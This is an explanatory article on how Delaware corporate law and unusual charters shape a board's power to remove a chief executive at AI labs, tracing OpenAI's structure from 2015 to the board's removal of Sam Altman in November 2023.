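# How corporate structure affects board power to remove chief executives at AI labs

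## How a company dismisses its chief executive

A company's chief executive runs it from day to day, and its board of directors, a small group that oversees the business, can normally dismiss the chief executive. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have set up this power in some unusual ways, partly because several of their founders thought the technology too dangerous to leave to investors. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave a trust with no financial stake the right to elect most of its directors. The founders of Google and Meta kept most of the shareholder votes. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back in the job within a week, the only time a dismissal at a leading lab has been reversed.

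Two legal powers matter in a dispute over removing a chief executive. Dismissal power is the legal authority to end the chief executive's appointment. Electing power is the right to choose and remove directors, and whoever has it can undo a board's decision by changing the board. People with neither power may still get their way, because staff can resign and investors or suppliers can withhold money. Lawyers writing in LegalTech News about the OpenAI affair warned against confusing legal control with actual power. But these threats work by putting pressure on the people who hold the legal powers, so this section starts with the law. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, and its corporation law largely governs both powers at the two companies.

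### The vote in the boardroom

A Delaware corporation has a charter, which it files with the state, and bylaws, which are internal rules that must not contradict the charter. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. The statute covers how a company chooses its officers and fills vacancies, but not how it removes them. Judges treat removal as part of the board's general authority. Officers serve at the board's pleasure unless they have a contract, according to a treatise that Vice Chancellor Noble of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, quoted in *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015). *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by three governance specialists, calls the chief executive the board's delegate.

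By default, each director has one vote, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. If only three members of a five-person board attend a meeting, two of them can lawfully dismiss the chief executive. Acting without a meeting is harder, because every director must consent in writing. A chief executive who also sits on the board can therefore force a meeting by refusing to sign, though a conference call counts as a meeting.

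Directors need no notice of a regular meeting or its agenda, but a special meeting is unlawful unless every director has had due notice. This difference largely decided *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (2014), the leading case on dismissing a founder. As Justice Jacobs recounted, Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Texas maker of energy-trading software, and still held most of its common stock after investors put in $40 million. The company projected revenue of $85 million for 2010 but took in less than $35 million. By October 2012 the other four directors had agreed to replace him. They had lawyers draft a resolution and kept the plan secret because Klaassen still had access to the bank accounts, intellectual property and staff. At the regular meeting on 1 November, they sent him out of the room, made their final decision, called him back and voted 4–0 to replace him, with Klaassen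 abstaining.

Klaassen argued that the other directors should have warned him. With warning, he might have used his stock to change the board before it could act, and the Court of Chancery had undone decisions made at special meetings largely for that reason. Jacobs found no duty to warn anyone before a regular meeting, and left open whether the earlier rulings were still good law. One director had also given Klaassen a false reason for the general counsel's presence. Such deception makes a dismissal voidable at most, meaning that a court may set it aside. But Klaassen had helped his successor settle in, negotiated a consulting contract and signed a document recognising the change, so the court held that he had accepted his removal.

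A board that relies on surprise still risks having a court invalidate its action. In a dispute that reached the Delaware Supreme Court (2021), the trial court had invalidated board action because one director deceived another to establish a quorum. Directors also cannot safely assume that a meeting is a regular one. Mondaq's *Bait and Switch Board Meetings* describes how directors of a company called Altumind removed two officers at the first board meeting in its three-year history. The president had called the meeting ad hoc, and the court classed it as special.

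### Replacing the directors

Stockholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and the candidates with the most votes win. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the charter gives it more or fewer. This allows some founders to hold supervoting stock, which gives them more votes than their economic stake would. Between elections, holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove any director, with or without cause. A company's bylaws cannot require more than a majority. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017) describes how a judge struck down a Nutrisystem bylaw that required a two-thirds vote. Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* reports that the Court of Chancery repeated that rule in 2010, when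 it rejected a bylaw that would have shrunk a board.

John Gorman, the majority stockholder of Westech Capital, a financial company in Texas, tried to replace its chief executive without going through the board. In July 2014 he used his majority to amend the bylaws so that stockholders could remove officers, then removed the chief executive, Gary Salamone, and elected himself. Noble held the bylaw invalid. He reasoned that choosing who runs the company is a substantive business decision, and that a board without that choice could hardly set a long-term strategy. The bylaw could also have led stockholders and the board to replace each other's chief executives endlessly. Noble advised majority stockholders to change the board's membership instead. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* notes that a charter, unlike a bylaw, can reserve the removal of officers to stockholders.

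So the majority holder acts through the board, which can take as little as an afternoon. Suppose a company's five directors vote 3–2 to dismiss the chief executive, and a stockholder with 60% of the votes wants the chief executive back. The stockholder signs a written consent removing the three directors who voted for dismissal. A written consent replaces a vote at a meeting if its signers hold enough votes to pass the measure with every share present. Removing directors takes more than half the votes, so 60% is enough, and no prior notice is necessary. The three directors are out once the consent reaches the company, and the other stockholders are notified afterwards. The two remaining directors are too few for a quorum, but by default they can still fill the vacancies. They appoint three new directors, and the new board votes to reinstate the chief executive. Replacing only one of the three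 would also have been enough, since it would have given the supporters of reinstatement a 3–2 majority. The new directors must use their own judgment, so the stockholder cannot order them to reinstate the chief executive, but they know when they accept their seats that the stockholder wants this result.

Some charters forbid stockholders to act by written consent. The stockholder then needs a meeting, and only the board, or someone authorised by the charter or bylaws, can call a special meeting. If none is called, the stockholder must wait for the annual meeting. If the directors delay the annual meeting, any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order it once 30 days have passed since its scheduled date or, if no date was set, 13 months since the last annual meeting.

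A staggered board makes replacing directors slower still. Its directors are divided into up to three classes, which stand for election in different years. Unless the charter provides otherwise, stockholders can remove them only for cause, which means something like serious misconduct. A disagreement about the chief executive would not qualify. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016) reports that the for-cause rule is valid only with a staggered board or with cumulative voting, which lets holders put all their votes on one candidate. Suppose the company in the example has three classes, of two, two and one. If one of the directors who voted for dismissal belongs to the first class, the 60% holder gains a friendly majority at the next annual meeting, up to a year away. If the first class consists of the chief executive's two supporters, nothing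 changes until the meeting after that. Had the vote gone 5–0, the holder would need three new seats and so at least two annual meetings, by which time a successor would have had a year or more in the job.

A majority stockholder can get around a staggered board if the bylaws fix the number of directors. The stockholder can amend the bylaws to enlarge the board, for example from five to seven, and fill the two new seats, turning a 2–3 minority into a 4–3 majority. A staggered board is therefore a reliable defense against a majority stockholder only if the charter prevents this, because stockholders cannot amend the charter until the board proposes the amendment.

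Klaassen tried the same counterattack in June 2013, seven months after his dismissal. He delivered written consents to remove two directors and elect three. The Court of Chancery upheld one removal and one election and rejected the rest. Allegro's charter and a stockholders' agreement had divided the board among directors chosen by the preferred stock, directors chosen by the common stock and directors who needed wider support, so a holder of most of the common stock could not elect most of the board alone.

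When two groups each claim control of a company, any stockholder or director, or the officer whose post is disputed, can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who holds each office. The court can order that the leadership stay unchanged until it rules. Earlier in the Westech dispute, such an order kept Salamone as chief executive.

### Whose interests the directors serve

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty toward the corporation and those whose interests it serves. According to LegalTech News, care requires directors to be reasonably informed before they decide, and loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests above their own. Directors may rely in good faith on reports from officers and outside experts.

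Courts rarely overturn a board's decision to dismiss a chief executive. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that informed, disinterested directors acting in good faith decided properly. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* traces the presumption to section 141(a), which puts the board in charge of the business, so judges should not remake its decisions in hindsight. A dismissed chief executive who challenges the board's judgment must first show that the directors were careless about the facts, acted in bad faith or had a personal interest in the outcome. Klaassen alleged personal interest, claiming that two directors wanted a profitable exit for the investors and that a third wanted his job, which that director then got. The courts never ruled on the claim because his later conduct had already defeated his case. The rule also protects a board's decision to keep a chief executive, and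 it applies even when the board chose badly.

A corporation's legal form determines what counts as its interest. In a conventional corporation, directors serve the company and, ultimately, its stockholders as a whole. Stockholders can sue directors to recover their own losses or, in a derivative suit, on the company's behalf.

A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders. Some nonprofits have members who elect the directors much as stockholders would. If a nonprofit has no members, or its only members are the directors, the board chooses its own successors. The same few people can then both dismiss the chief executive and elect directors, and nobody outside the board can vote to reverse their decisions. Delaware courts judge their conduct by the standards used for business directors, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* in 1991, but they owe their loyalty to the charitable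 mission.

Commentators disagree about how far that loyalty goes when the nonprofit owns a valuable business. Lawyers in LegalTech News doubted that OpenAI's directors could put humanity's interests first and disregard those of the subsidiary's investors and employees. Contributors to the CLS Blue Sky Blog thought that directors must be disciplined in serving the mission, especially when the subsidiary is worth more than its parent. The second view seems to fit charity law better. Investors in a subsidiary have the rights that their contracts give them, and the parent's ownership of the business does not make its directors stewards for those investors.

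A charity has no stockholders who could sue its directors, so the state attorney general, acting for the public, is mainly responsible for holding them to its purpose. Charles Oberly, for whom the 1991 case is named, was Delaware's attorney general. Under the Delaware Code's *Powers*, the attorney general can also ask a court to dissolve any corporation, charitable or not, or to stop it from doing business that it has no authority to do. Anyone who asks the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian for a deadlocked charity must send the attorney general a copy of the request within a week.

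A public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. But the directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and a decision about the balance satisfies their legal duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A PBC board could therefore dismiss a chief executive who delivers high profits but neglects the public benefit, or keep that chief executive, and have a good defence either way.

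Only stockholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation (PBC) balances profit against other interests, and together the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. For a private PBC worth $100 billion, the threshold is $2 billion, but it falls to $2 million if the company lists its shares. The attorney general has no special role here and, without shares, would seem unable to bring such a suit.

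Limited partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs), the forms OpenAI used for its for-profit arm from 2019, are governed by a contract among their owners. Delaware law lets that contract reduce or eliminate fiduciary duties, but not the basic obligation to deal in good faith under the contract. The contract also determines who can dismiss whom, and may give that power solely to one manager or general partner. Partners and members can sue, but the contract may leave them few grounds. If a limited partnership formally adopts a public benefit, the Delaware Code sets the same thresholds of 2% and $2 million for suits by its partners.

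In one LLC case that Jacobs summarised, the contract let two of the three managers act by written consent. Two of them used this power to merge the company into a new corporation without telling the third, who controlled 75% of the company before the merger and held only a minority stake after it. Had he known, he could have removed one of them first. The Court of Chancery undid the merger because the two managers had breached their duty of loyalty. He might well have lost if the contract had waived that duty.

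### Limits in charters and contracts

A charter can give one director more votes than the others, and majorities are then counted by votes, not by directors. On a board of five where the chief executive has three votes and the rest have one each, all four of the others must agree to a dismissal, and they win 4–3. If the chief executive has four votes, the others can only tie. They also could not hold a valid meeting by themselves, because a quorum is counted by votes too. Less drastically, the charter or the bylaws can require four votes out of five for a dismissal.

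The charter can also let one class of stock elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Even a holder of 60% of the ordinary votes cannot do so. Start-up investors rely on similar arrangements. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms take board seats along with preferred stock that carries special privileges, and use the board to influence the hiring and firing of senior managers. The same device later gave a trust at Anthropic and a foundation at OpenAI the power to elect directors.

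Until recently it was less clear how much of the board's authority a company could sign away in a private agreement. The test case concerned a 2014 stockholder agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis. The board needed his written consent for 18 categories of action, including borrowing, issuing stock and paying dividends, according to Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Common Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024). It also needed his consent to appoint senior officers, so it could not have appointed a new chief executive without the old one's signature. He could also select a majority of the directors and decide who sat on any committee, according to Justia's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*.

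A pension fund that held shares sued, and in February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held many of these terms void because they took away powers that section 141(a) reserves to the board. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis, holding claims regarding stockholder agreement are time-barred* (2026) points out that the court accepted the terms would have been valid if the parties had put them in the charter instead of a stockholder agreement.

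Delaware's legislature responded within months. Under a new section 122(18), a company can promise a current or future stockholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with a named person's consent, and section 141(a) does not prevent this. The drafters placed the rule among the powers that the statute grants every corporation (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2024). A term that would be unlawful in a charter remains unenforceable in a contract. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* explains that the change covers older agreements but not lawsuits that were already under way, so the Moelis appeal continued under the old law.

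On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling and restored the founder's vetoes (Bloomberg Government, *Moelis Founder's Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court*, 2026). It did not decide whether the vetoes had been proper. The court reasoned that the terms were voidable rather than void, because they could lawfully have gone into the charter, and that the plaintiff had waited too long by challenging them after nine years (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026).

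A founder who owns shares can now negotiate a contract in which the company agrees not to dismiss its chief executive without the founder's consent. The founder must obtain that promise as a stockholder rather than through an employment agreement, because Section 122(5) keeps any contract that empowers an officer subject to the board's authority. Directors still owe their fiduciary duties when they sign such a contract. If a later board breaks the promise, the company faces whatever remedies the law governing the contract allows.

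### The office, the board seat and the pay

A dismissed chief executive does not automatically lose a seat on the board. Klaassen remained a director of Allegro after his dismissal, joined two board committees and gave feedback on his successor's employment agreement. The other directors had no power to remove him from the board. Some companies tie the seat to the office, as Westech's bylaws did, so a dispute over who is chief executive is also a dispute over the board seat. A nonprofit board that chooses its own members can remove a chief executive from both posts at the same meeting, as OpenAI's board did with Altman.

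An employment contract may promise severance if the company dismisses the chief executive without "cause". The contract defines that term for itself, and it is unrelated to the cause that stockholders may need to remove a director from a staggered board. The directors can still vote for dismissal without cause, but the company then owes the severance, and a large enough sum may make them hesitate. A chief executive can also remain in office after the contract ends. Salamone's employment contract at Westech had expired, by Gorman's account, but Salamone remained chief executive because nobody had validly elected a successor.

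## 2015 to 2023: OpenAI's nonprofit and its capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit mainly because they did not want a company that answered to shareholders to build very powerful AI first. They were thinking of Google, which owned DeepMind, then the leading AI lab. In a 2015 email, Sam Altman suggested that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", while the people working on it earned start-up pay if it succeeded. The email appears in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees.

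At its launch that December, OpenAI (2015) described its research as free from financial obligations and named Altman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, as co-chairs. Its backers had committed $1 billion, but tax filings show only about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, according to a motion OpenAI (2025) filed in the lawsuit Musk brought against it in 2024.

The nonprofit's legal charter, filed on 8 December 2015, gave it no stock. Its stated purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would "benefit the public", with open-source release "when applicable". In April 2020 OpenAI changed the purpose to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The directors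 owed their loyalty to this purpose, but it was broad. If they disagreed about whether a chief executive was serving humanity by moving fast or endangering it, directors on both sides could vote in good faith.

OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's attorney general, let the board remove any officer without cause, including the president, whom the bylaws made chief executive. The directors were also the only voting members, so they elected the board every year and could remove any director at any time, with or without cause. The president or any two directors could call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice by phone or email.

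### The dispute over control, 2017 to 2018

Musk doubted the nonprofit form before OpenAI launched, writing in November 2015 that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", a C corp being an ordinary company with shareholders. By 2017 his co-founders had come to favor a similar structure because they needed more computing power than donations could buy. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, estimated that July that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. He, Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, agreed to add a for-profit company and then spent six weeks negotiating who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages from the talks to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI chose which ones to publish, but most of the terms below are in the words of Musk or Shivon Zilis, his liaison with the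 lab.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own most of the equity. Zilis put Musk's share at 50–60% in a message to Brockman. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had first suggested 90%, according to Arab News' *Musk 'wanted 90 percent' of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*. In a September 2017 email, Musk proposed that his investment round appoint four directors and the common shareholders three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. He repeated in court that his majority stake and his four of the seven seats would eventually have been diluted, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*.

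The email supports him only in part. Musk would have appointed four directors. On a board of seven, the other three could not have dismissed him as chief executive, but on a board of 16, the other twelve could have outvoted his appointees. Musk also proposed that nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could then have blocked a change, so his appointees could have stopped the board from growing and preserved his control.

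The co-founders nearly accepted. On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would be much more important than any individual. The staff revolt of November 2023 suggests that Musk was at least partly right. Their email also asked Altman why the chief executive title was so important to him. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

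The co-founders also worried about succession. A chief executive with a majority of the equity can choose a successor. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman testified that Musk had talked of perhaps passing control to his children.

In October, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asked through Zilis for two more seats on the nonprofit's board and for a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time. They never agreed. By November the co-founders were privately considering removing Musk from the board, and Brockman wrote in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out". The registration form from that August lists three directors: Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, who was also president. If the board had not changed since, two votes would have been enough to remove Musk.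 The co-founders did not do so, partly because Sutskever thought it would be wrong to force him out. Musk tried to persuade them to merge OpenAI into Tesla, failed, and resigned from the board in February 2018.

Musk's lawyers later used the same journal to argue that his co-founders had deceived him about their commitment to the nonprofit. A jury sided with Altman in 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

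### The 2019 structure

OpenAI still needed money, so in 2018 it decided to create a for-profit subsidiary. It announced the subsidiary in March 2019 and called it a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019).

The original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top of the structure, and its board continued to choose its own members. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the business on the nonprofit's behalf. The business was a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs it, and limited partners, who put in money or work and share the profits. OpenAI GP was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. OpenAI LP had about 100 employees at the time, most of OpenAI's staff.

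OpenAI later added another company, OpenAI Global, LLC, to accommodate Microsoft. By 2023 this was the capped-profit company, and Microsoft held a minority interest in it. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, a holding company that pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and the other investors owned the rest. OpenAI GP also managed OpenAI Global.

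Altman became chief executive of the partnership in 2019, but the nonprofit's board had the power to dismiss him. The investors had no board of their own. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI GP, which controlled the partnership. The nonprofit's directors therefore controlled the business more directly than a majority stockholder, who has to work through a separate board. Not for Private Gain (2025) drew this contrast in a second letter that May.

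The directors' control also did not depend on how much of the business the nonprofit owned. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) infers from a tax filing that the nonprofit's economic interest was 50% or less. If votes had been allocated by economic interest, the investors and employees could have had at least half of them.

Tax law gave OpenAI a reason to separate voting power from investment. A charity that goes into business with investors may lose its tax exemption if the venture ends up serving the investors. In a case about the hospital group St. David's, a federal appeals court said it would presume that such a partnership furthers the charity's purpose if the charity keeps control. Aprill and colleagues thought that the structure's designers had painstakingly protected the exemption, following guidance from the tax authorities that did not strictly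 apply to them. An investor with the power to elect the nonprofit's directors would have weakened that protection. When OpenAI applied for its exemption in 2016, it had told the tax authorities that it did not intend to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

### The profit cap

The cap limited each investor's total return, and the first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap once it had returned $1 billion. If it returned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. If OpenAI failed, the investor could lose the whole $10 million.

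OpenAI argued that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors and employees, so most of the money would go to the nonprofit. But the cap did little to reduce investors' interest in who ran the company, because they received each extra dollar until they reached it. An investor whose stake had grown tenfold could still gain another 90 times the original investment, and so had about as much reason as an ordinary shareholder to resist the dismissal of a chief executive if it might lower the company's value.

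OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected later rounds to have lower ones. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, after the first round, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune (2019) what Microsoft's cap was. The figure became public years later at the Musk trial, in a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to Microsoft's board. The memo projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported. That is about seven times the investment, which is consistent with Altman's remark.

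Microsoft's $92 billion cap was also designed to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received the full amount, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. Leaving inflation aside, four annual increases would take it to about $191 billion. The longer OpenAI took to pay, the more of its profits would go to Microsoft before the nonprofit received any excess from that stake. OpenAI dropped the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

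### Rules to protect the mission

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI described two rules for directors. Only a minority of them could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, which meant at most three on a board of eight or two on a board of six. Directors with stakes also could not vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the nonprofit's mission might conflict, such as decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

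The announcement did not say whether only directors without financial stakes could vote on dismissing a chief executive. Directors who thought the chief executive was putting growth ahead of safety could have argued that this restriction applied. The argument would have been weaker if their complaint was simply that the chief executive had misled them. The announcement also did not say who would decide whether the restriction applied.

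The contracts put the mission ahead of profit. They referred to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the nonprofit's legal charter, which says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Investors and employees signed documents that began with a large purple box warning that the partnership might never make a profit, and that the general partner had no obligation to make one and could reinvest all the cash in research. The agreement for the company in which Microsoft invested had a similar warning and advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

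Delaware lets a company's operating agreement change fiduciary duties, so the purple box in OpenAI's agreement would have made it hard for an investor to win a lawsuit over a dismissal that destroyed much of the company's value. The directors could have answered that their first duty was to the mission and that the investor had agreed to this in writing.

Altman cited the safeguards when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. He said that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors, that most of the board remained independent, and that the independent directors held no equity.

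### What Microsoft and the other investors received

By late 2023 Microsoft owned 49% of the capped-profit company, according to Aprill and colleagues. It had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early language model, in 2020 and invested another $10 billion in 2023. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026).

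Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board had the power to determine when OpenAI had achieved it. The directors who could dismiss Altman could therefore also decide when Microsoft's rights to new technology ended. In return, Microsoft seems to have had the right to block certain transactions, as trial testimony indicated, according to AIChief's *Musk's Lawyers' Ill-Advised Attack on Microsoft's Decision Rights*, a brief summary of reporting by The Verge. Such a right would not normally cover the choice of a chief executive.

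Neither Microsoft nor venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global had a seat on the board or a vote to elect or remove directors, though venture investors normally expect some say in a company they fund. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, quoted Karen Brenner of New York University, who found it unusual that people who supplied so much capital had no control over its use. The board could act without consulting or warning investors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly learned of Altman's dismissal in November 2023 one minute before the public.

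The investors' remaining leverage was the threat to withhold further money, as far as their contracts allowed. Confino thought that Microsoft had even more leverage because OpenAI's technology ran on Microsoft's computers. Directors could have ignored Microsoft if only votes and contracts mattered, but not if they wanted OpenAI to keep training models.

### The employees' share

Employees had interests much like those of the investors. OpenAI gave them rights to a share of the partnership's profits, called profit participation units, and capped these too. It wanted to offer something close to start-up equity because it was recruiting from companies that could pay in stock. The units gave employees no say in who sat on the nonprofit's board.

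By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing holdings that would value the business at $80 billion to $90 billion, so employees with units could lose money almost at once in a leadership crisis. Aprill and colleagues wrote that the staff's protest against Altman's dismissal might have meant more if they had not stood to gain financially. That is fair, though a financial interest does not show that the protest was insincere. The 2019 rules kept people with large stakes from dominating the board's votes, but did not limit the influence of several hundred employees who had stakes, no votes and good offers from other employers.

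### Six directors

In March 2019 the nonprofit had eight directors. The 2016 bylaws had allowed only seven, so OpenAI must have amended them by then. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Zilis. Karnofsky left in 2021. Will Hurd, a former congressman, and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University, joined that year, bringing the board to nine.

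Three directors left in 2023. Hoffman left in March, citing possible conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. Zilis left the same month, as Musk prepared to launch a competitor, xAI. Hurd left in the summer to run for president. The board replaced none of them, and nobody else had the right to fill the seats.

The departures lowered the number of votes needed for a dismissal from five, with all nine directors voting, to four. The six directors on the nine-member board who did not work for OpenAI could have supplied the five votes without any employee. On the six-member board, only three outsiders remained, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, and they needed one of the three employees to join them. Altman had told the Senate that a majority of the board was independent, but this was no longer true if independence means not working for the company.

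Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive because four is a majority of the six directors, and also a quorum if the other two stay away. Under the 2016 bylaws, the four would not have needed a meeting. Acting as members, they could have removed the other two from the board by signing a written consent, without notice. As the entire remaining board, they could then have dismissed the chief executive by a second, unanimous consent. OpenAI may have changed these terms when it enlarged the board, but whichever procedure the four used, no stockholder could replace them afterwards.

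## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the outside directors their fourth vote. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had made no plans because it did not seem feasible. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of 2023 gave him one. He recalled talking to the three outside directors first and gathering screenshots only after they asked for them, which suggests a shorter effort than the year of collecting evidence that Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes.

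### The directors' reasons

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman, which he thought D'Angelo had probably requested. It opened with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to shut the discussions down. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

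Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had told him, for example, that Altman misreported a company lawyer's view on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety board. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati later said under oath that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe him. Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always".

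Sutskever had checked little of this himself. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer in question, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. His memo suggested colleagues for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He said in the deposition that he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters, though no new fact had changed his mind.

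The lawyers in LegalTech News doubted that the directors had engaged enough with the relevant information to satisfy their duty of care. The directors had a reasonable answer, at least under the 2016 bylaws. Those bylaws protected anyone who relied in good faith on information from OpenAI's officers and employees, and two of the most senior had supplied the information in this case.

The outside directors had their own complaints. Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause, led to his dismissal, according to Fortune (2026). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that she also cited "his manipulation of board processes". In a video deposition reported by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley described repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behavior and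 said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. She had thought OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but it depended on managers keeping the board informed.

The directors' best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified that the board learned of it from social media. Slashdot quotes an account in which she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. The two accounts are compatible, and Altman did not tell the board in either.

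Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, California Insider reported. Murati stood by her criticisms but called them "completely management related". The directors testified mostly about honesty, whereas early press reports had described a dispute over how fast to commercialise AI. Safety was relevant because a board that gets false information about safety reviews cannot oversee them.

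David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion depended on facts he had not investigated, but his general point about a board's duty is hard to dispute.

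The directors may also have worried about losing their majority. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and complimentary about Anthropic. He considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported her removal. Removing her would have taken four votes, from Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and either D'Angelo or McCauley. The three employees would then have outnumbered the two remaining outsiders and could have filled every vacancy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that Altman wanted a permanent majority of this kind, though this is an inference about his motives. Sutskever's vote could have given either side control of the board.

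### The vote

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The vote was 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman and Brockman, the other two directors, took no part.

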